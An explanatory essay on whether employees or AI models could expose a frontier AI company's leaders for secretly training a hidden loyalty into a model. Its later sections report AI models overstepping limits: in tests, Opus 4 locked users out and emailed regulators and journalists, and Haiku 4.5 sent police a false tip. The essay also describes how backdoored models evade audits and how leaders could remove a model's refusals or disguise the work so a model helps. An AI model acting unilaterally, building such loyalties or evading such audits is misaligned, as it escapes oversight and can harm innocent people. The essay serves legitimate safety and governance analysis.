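# Can whistleblowers expose misuse of AI by a developer's own leaders?

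## What misuse by leaders would look like and what exposing it requires

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Whistleblowers have exposed wrongdoing at banks, hospitals, armies and drug makers. Most discussion of whistleblowing at companies that build advanced AI concerns products that may be unsafe or poorly tested. A narrower question is whether employees could expose such a company's leaders if they secretly used its AI for their own ends. These leaders would also run the reporting lines, decide who knows what and approve promotions.

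Suppose the chief executive of a large AI company asks five trusted engineers to alter the next model before its release. They secretly add training examples that teach it to favour the chief executive's interests when those are at stake and behave normally otherwise. The model passes the company's safety tests because none of them checks for this behaviour. Ministries start using it to draft regulations, banks to screen transactions, and other firms to write software. A year later, a legislature considers a bill to break up the company. Working in several offices at once, the model slants a summary, omits a document, and leaves a weakness in some code. Each lapse looks like an ordinary error, and only the chief executive and the five engineers know that the model was trained to act this way.

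The company in this story is a frontier developer, which is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models (some laws draw the line by the computing power used). Its chief executive is engaged in leadership misuse, the use of a developer's AI by its own executives, founders or controlling owners for illegitimate ends, such as seizing power or secretly steering the model's behaviour. This definition depends heavily on what counts as illegitimate. A chief executive who announces that the company's chatbot will take a firmer line on some political question is exercising control openly, and customers can leave. It is less clear whether asking the best unreleased model for lobbying advice is legitimate. The hidden alteration is easy to condemn once all the facts are out, but an employee who comes across one fragment of it may have no idea which kind of case it belongs to.

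### How a few people could use AI to gain power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes the wider danger. Seizing power has always required many people to fight and to run the government, and the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. AI that can do their work removes the need for their cooperation.

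Davidson and colleagues describe three routes. First, heads of state or military commanders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone. Second, leaders of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then adopt, including military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Third, a few senior people could keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, and use it to gather power until a coup became feasible. A company's leaders could take the second or third route, since neither requires public office. If a plot needs help from fewer officers and clerks, fewer people are in a position to report it.

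The main proposed remedies are rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, access to top models for several independent parties, and closer government oversight of frontier projects. Protection for whistleblowers is another. The argument for these remedies depends on AI that outperforms people in every area and on institutions that give it real authority. Nobody has shown that a developer's leaders have attempted such misuse.

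The component in the hypothetical, a secret loyalty, has had closer technical study. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. One example it gives of a principal is an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. It also describes the paper's two scales for such loyalties. One is how broadly the loyalty activates, from a narrow trigger that the attacker picks to the model's own continuous reading of its situation. The other is how freely the model then acts, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever it judges useful. The chief executive's model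 is far along both scales because it has to recognise the bill as a threat and work out what to do about it.

Researchers have built only limited versions of models with hidden loyalties. In work described in a LessWrong post, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could study only the models' inputs and outputs could not distinguish them from ordinary models when given realistic levels of access. Questioning the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure. Separate experiments have demonstrated parts of a more ambitious version, such as planting data in web-scale training sets and creating hidden behaviour that survives safety training.

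In one released product, a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, systematically looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who made it. If that explanation is right, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, but a user would have had trouble distinguishing it from one.

If testing from outside misses even narrow loyalties, the people who saw the training become a much more important source of evidence. Auditors with access to the training data or the model's internals would have more evidence to examine, but in the hypothetical the chief executive decides whether they get that access.

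### What the safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

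Among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic comes closest to naming misuse by a developer's own leaders as a risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not get significant help from its AI in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require internal usage rules, backed by monitoring, controls or compartmentalisation (dividing work so that each person knows only what their part requires), and the restrictions should reach "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic also wants an argument either that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are unlikely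 to cause a catastrophe on their own even if someone has.

Anthropic lists all of that as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It does promise that if it has such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument along those lines and delay development if necessary. Its own plan, whatever others do, includes what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from the published principles for its models. A search like that might well catch the five engineers, provided the chief executive could not exempt their project. Anthropic's position on insiders has changed over time. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that in May 2025 it excluded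 all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard at the time had to withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company judges that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with insider misuse in these areas, and it requires nothing more for now. The framework requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when a model is released to outside users, not for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Some of the security measures it suggests could still help, such as dedicated insider-risk teams and reviews of training data for tampering. But background checks screen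 new hires, so they would not stop a founder, and access restrictions bind a chief executive only if a subordinate can refuse to grant access.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Secretly and illegitimately gaining political influence might do neither. For models at its highest level of danger, OpenAI wants defences that hold against malicious actors "either internal or external", but its safeguards address two main sources of harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model, meaning roughly one that causes harm of its own accord. The chief executive's model fits neither category well, because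 its users are innocent and it is doing what its makers trained it to do.

These omissions create practical problems for would-be whistleblowers. Companies look hardest for the risks on their lists, so routine testing is unlikely to turn up evidence of a hidden loyalty. OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report breaches of their frameworks, but someone who suspects the chief executive may find no clause that the conduct clearly breaks, and so have to argue first that it counts as a breach. Legislators who borrow a framework's idea of catastrophic risk can write the same omissions into law.

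Fraud by leaders is a crime whether or not a safety policy lists it, and company codes of conduct apply to executives too. Adding misuse by leaders to a safety framework would not change much by itself, because leaders also apply the framework. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject what its internal safety group recommends, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer ordinarily decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board.

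### Reporting, warning and leaking

People use "whistleblowing" for at least three different acts. One is disclosing wrongdoing that a company is concealing, as when an engineer tells a director, a regulator or a reporter that the chief executive ordered a hidden loyalty built into an AI model.

Warning the public that a technology is dangerous is different from exposing misuse by a company's leaders. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said at the time that Google had acted responsibly. Such a warning can be correct and influential, and may prompt regulators to look harder at the industry. But it rests mostly on arguments that outsiders can examine for themselves, and they can't learn from it what a particular executive did.

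What a leak exposes depends on the documents. Screenshots of an unreleased product expose no misconduct, but altered training data, together with the message ordering the alteration, would come close to proving it. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied internal research and gave it to the US securities regulator and the *Wall Street Journal*. Those documents supported her report of alleged wrongdoing.

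Only a report of hidden wrongdoing, or a leak that supports one, can expose misuse by leaders. Most of the AI industry's many resignations, open letters and leaked memos may therefore have no bearing on whether secret misuse by leaders would come out.

### Five conditions and three kinds of control

Five things have to go right for a report to expose the chief executive in the hypothetical. Leaders can influence each one because they control the company's channels, information and employees' careers.

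| Condition | What it means in the hypothetical | What leaders can use against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Someone sees enough of the project to recognise it | Information, careers |
| Willingness | That person decides to speak, probably on partial evidence | Careers, information |
| Channel | A route exists that does not run through the chief executive | Channels |
| Protection | The person keeps job, shares and reputation, or can win them back | Careers |
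| Capable recipient | Whoever gets the report can check it and has the power to act | Channels, information |

Unlike the other requirements, protection is not always necessary, because some brave or reckless people speak out without it. But nobody can plan on such a person being there to witness the misuse.

Leaders' control of information most directly limits who can see misuse. A chief executive can keep the team small, give the project a dull name and restrict access to its files. This control also makes employees less willing to report, since an engineer who has seen one odd dataset can think of several innocent explanations for it and risks looking foolish. It also makes reports harder to confirm. A regulator who receives a tip that a model has a hidden loyalty needs training records and the model itself to confirm it, and the company holds both.

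An internal channel is a company's own route for reporting concerns, such as a hotline, a named officer or a board committee. Leaders usually design it and appoint the people who staff it. If the officer who reads the reports answers to the chief executive, a report may not only fail but also expose to the chief executive who has noticed the misuse and what they know. Leaders can also influence who sits on the board, and so whether the final recipient inside the company is independent enough to act. They have much less influence over recipients outside the company, though confidentiality agreements can make an employee afraid to approach one.

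Careers most clearly affect whether people are willing to report misuse and how well they are protected if they do. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits, loss of equity and other punishment for reporting. At a company whose shares have risen sharply, the equity may be worth more than years of salary. Less obviously, careers also affect who learns of the misuse in the first place. The chief executive chose the five engineers, who have the best view of the project, and they are there because someone judged them unlikely to object. Colleagues who might have objected never got access to it.

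The five conditions are likely to hold or fail together, because one person can interfere with all of them. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, a report would get through about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But a chief executive who is hiding a project has a reason to interfere with the hotline, the logs and people's promotions, while one with nothing to hide has little reason to interfere with any of them. A hotline that reliably catches middle managers padding their expenses therefore hasn't been shown to work against a chief executive.

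## What employees can see of secret projects and internal AI use

The five engineers who altered the chief executive's model are unlikely to report it, so exposure probably depends on the people who store the training data, run the computers, test the finished model or use it in their own work. How much these people see depends on how the company divides its work and what it does with unreleased models.

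### Restricted projects and unreleased models

A frontier developer has ordinary reasons to keep a project secret from most of its own staff. Competitors and foreign governments want its training methods, and every extra person who knows them could sell them or reveal them by accident. A legitimate project may therefore restrict its membership and files. An employee who hears that colleagues are working on something they can't discuss has learned very little about whether the project is legitimate, because an honest project would look the same from outside.

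Dividing a plan also limits what a single leak can reveal. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who knew firsthand how officials divided plans for this purpose. In the hypothetical, someone who prepared one batch of training examples about competition law could leak the whole batch without revealing anything that looked wrong.

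Some safety measures further limit what employees can see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation Apollo Research, recommends that developers grant access to their most advanced internal systems in tiers, according to need and perhaps security clearance. This would keep dangerous capabilities away from a rogue engineer, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice misuse by leaders, unless the tiers also restricted the chief executive and someone outside each project had the right to inspect it.

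Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. Anthropic already uses its most capable models extensively in-house for research and engineering, according to its August 2026 risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises. Once a company releases a model, customers, independent researchers, journalists and competitors examine it, and an odd result they publish may prompt an employee to investigate. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal deployment produces none of these signals. They add that companies tend to change internal models continuously, so there may be no release date by which someone has to test the model and document its behaviour.

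Internal models may also lack the safeguards of public ones. Kwon and Casper write that developers often use "helpful-only" models for research, which comply with any request. A company can let such a model read its private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, and some employees can rewrite the standing instructions that govern its behaviour. A helpful-only model would carry out an improper request from a chief executive that a public model might refuse, and no human assistant would need to know about it.

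The usage log, which records who asked an internal model for what, would often be the best evidence of what a leader did with the model. Few employees are likely to have access to it, and a company can legitimately restrict it because it contains trade secrets, unpublished results and colleagues' private questions. The people who do read it may be looking for stolen data or a malfunctioning model, and give little thought to misconduct by their own chief executive.

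Outsiders know little about how far any company restricts access to its projects and logs. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on whether developers use their internal systems with minimal scrutiny.

### How AI could reduce the number of witnesses

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI removes the need for many people's cooperation in a coup. The same argument applies inside a company. Suppose altering the model once took thirty people to write examples, build the software that feeds them into training, and check that the model still worked. Most wouldn't have known the aim, but each would have seen part of the work and could have asked about it. If AI agents do most of that work, five people may be enough, and the other twenty-five would never hear of the project.

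Anthropic has published figures on how much of its work AI does. In September 2026, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned public share sale. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code on an average day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

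Code output has grown so much that someone who in 2024 could read everything a colleague wrote in a day would now, at the same speed, get through about 2% of it (1/45 ≈ 0.022). Human review had already become the bottleneck by June, when Claude was writing 80% of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI can review code too, but then a person may never look at the suspicious part, and the model may or may not report it.

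These figures don't measure how many people know about a project, and more code doesn't mean proportionately more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined an earlier Anthropic figure, which showed staff adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some METR colleagues dispute this. A company might use such a gain to attempt more projects with the same staff, without reducing the number of people on each. The 26% is also an average across the company's research. A secret project could rely on AI much more than that if its leaders want few people involved, or much less if they don't want their requests to the AI logged.

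### The chance that somebody leaks

People often assume that someone always talks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on this, mainly to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out by now. In his model, the chance L that a secret shared by N people has leaked after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

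Here p is the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and φ is the chance that at least one of the N people does. Grimes assumes that everyone generally wants to keep the secret, that people leak independently, and that p is the same for everybody and doesn't change. He also assumes that a single leak exposes the secret, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders. This form of the formula applies only when the number of people stays constant; Grimes published a version for changing numbers in a *Correction* (2016).

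Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it was revealed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran PRISM, an internet surveillance programme, for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. For the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, he used 6,700 people and 25 years and got almost the same figure. For unsound forensic work at the FBI, he used 500 people and six years and got about 1 in 4,000.

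For 20 people and the lowest estimate of p, φ is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)²⁰, or about 0.000082. Over five years that gives a 0.04% chance of a leak. The same calculation for 2,000 people, and for the highest estimate, gives these results:

| People who know | Chance of a leak in five years, lowest p (0.00000409) | Chance of a leak in five years, highest p (0.000245) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
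| 2,000 | 4.0% | 86% |

Cutting the group from 2,000 people to 20 makes a leak about 35 to 100 times less likely. The absolute percentages are much less reliable. Hagen objects that Grimes fitted the model only to secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. If many secrets last, the true p could be lower than all three estimates. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other choices more than offset it.

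The largest of those choices was to count everyone at an institution as party to its secret. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that this includes the NSA's janitors, and that the number of people who knew about PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p would be 100 times higher, and the chance of a leak from a group of 20 would rise from 0.04% to 4%. Counting everyone therefore makes leaks look too rare, while the other flaw makes them look too likely, and nobody knows which has the larger effect. Robbins also notes that Grimes had no examples of secrets shared by only 10 or 20 people, the range that matters most for a hidden project at an AI company.

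The philosopher M Dentith, whose critique Hagen discusses, pointed out that none of the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets was a conspirator. Snowden was a contractor who found out about the surveillance, Peter Buxtun was a health official who learned of the Tuskegee study through his job, and Frederic Whitehurst hadn't taken part in the bad science he reported at the FBI laboratory. Hagen replies that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, which made discovery more likely. On this view, N should count everyone in a position to find out, whether or not they take part. The chief executive in the hypothetical has five accomplices, but perhaps fifty other employees handle the model's data, computers or tests. Compartmentalisation reduces the number of employees who could find out.

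The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leak doesn't fit a hand-picked team well. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. Five engineers who own valuable shares and are partly to blame for the project have a lot to lose by defecting. A colleague who discovers the project by chance has less to hide, though perhaps as much to lose in salary and shares.

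A leak may also expose nothing, or come too late. According to Grimes, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but the scandal became public only in 1998. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, adds that many plots need secrecy only until they succeed. If the altered model helps defeat the bill to break up the company, exposure two years later may lead to prosecutions but won't reverse the vote.

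### The traces that large projects leave

Training a frontier model in secret would be much harder than hiding a document. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that much training would occupy about 8,000 chips for a year. Someone has to allocate those chips, pay for their electricity and repair them when they fail. Other teams want the same chips and will ask where they have gone. Training also requires large amounts of data and produces saved copies of the model, test results and a history of code changes.

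AI can add to these records. Two engineers can agree on something in a corridor without leaving a trace, but if they delegate the work to an AI agent, they have to give it instructions, usually in writing. The agent's steps may also be logged. An employee with permission could use AI to search far more code and data than a person could read. A project with fewer human witnesses might therefore leave more evidence, if someone keeps the records and lets an independent person search them.

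This is a strong argument against a secret second frontier model, but a weaker one against the chief executive's plan, which adds some examples to a training run that the whole company already knows about. The computers, the budget and most of the staff would be there anyway. Fine-tuning an existing model, as Lamerton and Roger did, also takes far less computing power than training a frontier model from scratch. Records of the training data and code changes might still expose the alteration, but someone would have to know to look for it.

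A leader who privately uses an existing internal model to plan a campaign for power may leave even less for colleagues to notice. Staff already send the model many requests, and a few more would barely change the computing bill. The usage log might be the only direct evidence.

### Ways to make secret work more visible

One remedy is a log that leaders cannot edit. The company would send each entry, as it is created, to a copy held by someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an outside custodian. This arrangement would make Anthropic's planned logging of its development work much stronger. The log would preserve evidence, but someone would still have to read it. Leaders could also try to exempt a project from logging, so the custodian would need to know what the log should contain and investigate any gaps.

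Requiring several people's approval creates witnesses before any misuse occurs. Suppose nobody could add training data, change an important model's standing instructions or use a helpful-only version without the consent of someone outside the project. The chief executive would then have to recruit, deceive or overrule that person, and overruling a refusal would leave a record. The rule achieves little if the chief executive appoints every approver, or if approvers must consent to far more AI-written work than they can read. Kwon and Casper warn that no single checkpoint is enough when an AI system can call other systems, change the code they depend on and start new training runs. Stix and colleagues propose a separate board to oversee internal deployment, supported by a monitoring team. Whether such a board could catch the developer's chief executive would depend on who appointed its members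 and whether they could examine projects without asking permission.

Outside auditors depend less on the company for their careers than employees do. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the company's allocation of computing power, which could help them spot a large hidden training run. But if leaders have kept a project from the internal risk teams, evaluators with the same access will miss it too. They would need the right to request a complete list of projects and check it against the computing records.

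*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for employees, explains that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers also generally requires companies that have signed it to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days of access, and they may get the training data and a version of the model with minimal safeguards. The training data could help them find a secret loyalty. However, these evaluators examine the model and have no general brief to investigate how executives use it. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear regulation goes further, since US inspectors work on site and have real-time access to monitoring data.

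SB 53 gives California limited information about internal deployment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A chief executive's use of a model for political influence may not meet this definition.

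The state also has little ability to check what it receives. Kwon and Casper observe that the law requires companies to submit summaries but not the underlying test data, and that it doesn't provide for independent verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and made the internal-use assessments public. Legislators removed both provisions, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. A company can still be fined up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knew that a summary contained one would have a specific violation to report. But the summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, and the law gives employees no right to read them. An engineer who knows about a hidden project may therefore be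 unable to find out whether the company has told the state about it.

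## Whether AI models could report misuse themselves

If AI agents take over the work of the twenty-five people in the earlier example, they will handle the training examples, code and test results that those people would have seen. A model that recognised signs of misuse in this material could refuse the task, which might slow the project but wouldn't alert anyone outside it. It could report to someone inside the company, such as a security team or a board committee. It could also act without permission and contact a regulator, the police or a journalist. Developers have different rules for each of these responses, and a chief executive could defeat each in a different way.

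### What models have done in tests

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that in simulations where Opus 4 had access to a command line and its users were engaged in egregious wrongdoing, it frequently took drastic action if its standing instructions contained a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". It locked users out of computer systems and sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Subtler instructions produced similar but somewhat milder behaviour.

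In one test, the model managed information for a simulated drug company and was instructed to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with routine procedures. While answering a simulated user's simple, loosely related question, it found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the user could step in, it emailed the US drug regulator and the health department's inspector general, copying the securities regulator and the news outlet ProPublica. The email gave details that an investigator could have checked: the true number of events (142), the number the company intended to report (87) and the date on which executives planned to destroy the original data.

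Anthropic said that such whistleblowing had appeared only in tests that combined broad access to tools with special instructions to take initiative. A chief executive planning misuse would have no reason to write such instructions. For the system card, an automated classifier searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Opus 4 (14%) and 36 for Sonnet 4 (9%). These figures aren't a simple rate of whistleblowing, because they include other actions and depend on which scenarios the testers chose, many of which deliberately tempted or pressured the model.

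Later in 2025, Agrawal and colleagues' *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tested models from several companies in staged cases of misconduct. The rate of reporting to outsiders varied widely between model families. Telling the models to act morally raised it substantially, while making the task more complex, or giving the models more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. Work on a frontier model is usually complex and follows a set workflow, so models might report misconduct less often there than in a simple test.

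*Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes a Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026 in which researchers set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems. One found a loophole, cheating spread, and within 27 minutes the group had falsely "solved" 34 extremely hard problems. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheats by checking the fake proofs, warning other agents and complaining to the organisers, and they eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. They did this without being told to act boldly, but they were reporting other agents to the people in charge. An agent that suspects a chief executive would have to report the person in charge to someone else.

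None of these results shows how often a model would accuse innocent people. In the drug company test, Anthropic had scripted the fraud, so a report of it could hardly be wrong. Measuring false accusations would require many realistic cases in which suspicious records have an innocent explanation.

A model has sent a false report to the police, though it wasn't acting as a whistleblower. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to say it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Philadelphia police said the tip was dated 18 July and went to spam without reaching an investigator. Anthropic disclosed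 the incident on 9 October and said it had switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This precaution is sensible, but it also removes the most direct way for a model under test to contact an outsider.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its general-access models on a constitution, published in January 2026, that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic said in *Claude's new constitution* that it treats the constitution as the final authority, and that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it.

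In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help individuals or small groups concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to be the kind of check that Davidson and colleagues saw in the refusal of soldiers and officials. Claude should consider whether those seeking power are using a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The chief executive's hidden alteration fails at least the test of openness. Anthropic also absolutely prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. This rule is meant for flagrant cases, in which Claude knows it would be giving such help or thinks it quite likely.

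Anthropic takes a much more restrictive position. It accepts that in principle Claude could be right to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it had exhausted other options. But for now it wants Claude to rule this out, because it thinks Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may object in the conversation, decline to take part, or use a reporting channel opened to it by someone with the authority to do so. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, or that the company's official processes involve extreme misconduct, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage work or resist retraining.

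In the hypothetical, a model that followed these rules and understood the plan would refuse to write the training examples. It would explain its refusal to the engineer who asked for them, but he is one of the five accomplices, and nobody else would necessarily hear of it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those above the instructions of users. It forbids models to pursue goals from outside this chain, such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". The company reserves reporting for itself. It monitors use automatically and, after human review, may alert law enforcement to imminent threats of serious physical harm and other severe risks to public safety. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to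 choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

OpenAI also promises in the 2025 edition not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes. That commitment could cover a plan to defeat a bill by deception, but OpenAI's leaders would have to enforce it against themselves.

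OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. Under a new section, the model should support human oversight and flag evidence that this oversight has been compromised. A flag about a secret training project might be very useful if it reached an independent safety team, but it would achieve much less if it appeared only in a conversation with one of the five engineers.

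### The case for allowing reports, and the dangers

Leaders can retrain a model or shut it down, but it has no salary, vested equity or professional reputation for them to threaten. It can also read far more files than a person could, and may be the only witness to a project that uses very few people. If developers forbid models from reporting at all, they give up what could be a large number of witnesses just as the number of human ones may be falling.

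False alarms are also a serious problem because models handle so many tasks. Suppose a company's internal models handle a million tasks a year, ten of which involve real misuse, and the models report 80% of the real cases and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. They would make 8 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the reports would be right. An internal team could review these reports, at about three a day, and discard most of them. If the reports went directly to a regulator, the regulator would probably learn to ignore them, and many innocent employees would have come under suspicion.

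People could also manipulate a model into reporting. A rival, or an executive who wanted to discredit an employee, might plant a forged memo where the model would find it. Anthropic warned that Opus 4's interventions could misfire if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. A human investigator can check a memo with its supposed writer or a colleague, but a model may see only the files that someone has chosen to show it.

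Making models more accurate does less to reduce the danger to human control. A model that contacts the police or locks out its users whenever it judges them guilty acts against the people responsible for it. If its judgment or values are flawed, the same tendency can lead it to obstruct people trying to correct it. Even leaders guilty of serious misconduct could be right that a model should not decide alone what to do about them.

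The law is unsettled too. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that the EU's whistleblowing directive protects human whistleblowers, but asks whether it also protects someone who delegates reporting to an AI agent or builds a system that passes on concerns automatically. It is also unclear who would be liable for a wrongful report. An engineer might therefore be punished for installing a system that later reported the chief executive.

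A channel that the company authorises in advance would avoid much of this danger. The model would send its concern to someone who could examine the evidence, speak to those involved and decide whether to take it further. Anthropic's constitution already allows Claude to use such a channel. The channel would help against a chief executive only if it led to a board committee or an outside body that the chief executive doesn't control, and if both internal and public models could use it.

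Two hotlines for AI agents opened in September 2026, according to the same Ukrainian article. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built one for agents that can fetch web pages but do little else online. The agent puts its message into the web address it requests. This lets an agent send a report outside the company, but a company can block the address, disconnect the model from the internet or train it never to use the service.

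### How leaders could remove the disposition

A company can change a model's willingness to refuse or report by training it differently. In one test during the development of Opus 4, Anthropic set the model up behind a medical advice app and instructed it to help sell sham products. Early versions almost always complied. Anthropic then discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful standing instructions. It didn't think this was the only cause, and it made several changes to training to bring the final model's compliance back down to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. A leader who wanted a compliant model could leave out such data on purpose.

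Leaders may not even have to retrain a model to remove its refusals. Anthropic's testers used the company's strongest available helpful-only model to play the user, because other models would not readily write the harmful material that some tests required. OpenAI also describes models without the usual restrictions as useful for safety testing. OpenAI's published rules apply to the models it deploys publicly, and Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, so the published promises about refusal would not constrain a chief executive with access to an unrestricted model.

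An ordinary model might also help if the chief executive disguised the work. One agent could write examples about competition law, another could adjust their style, and a third could test the result, without any of them seeing the purpose. The engineers could also describe the project as research into detecting secret loyalties. This would be plausible because Lamerton and Roger trained models with hidden loyalties for such research. A model that accepted the explanation could help carry out the plot, but refusing all such requests would obstruct useful safety research.

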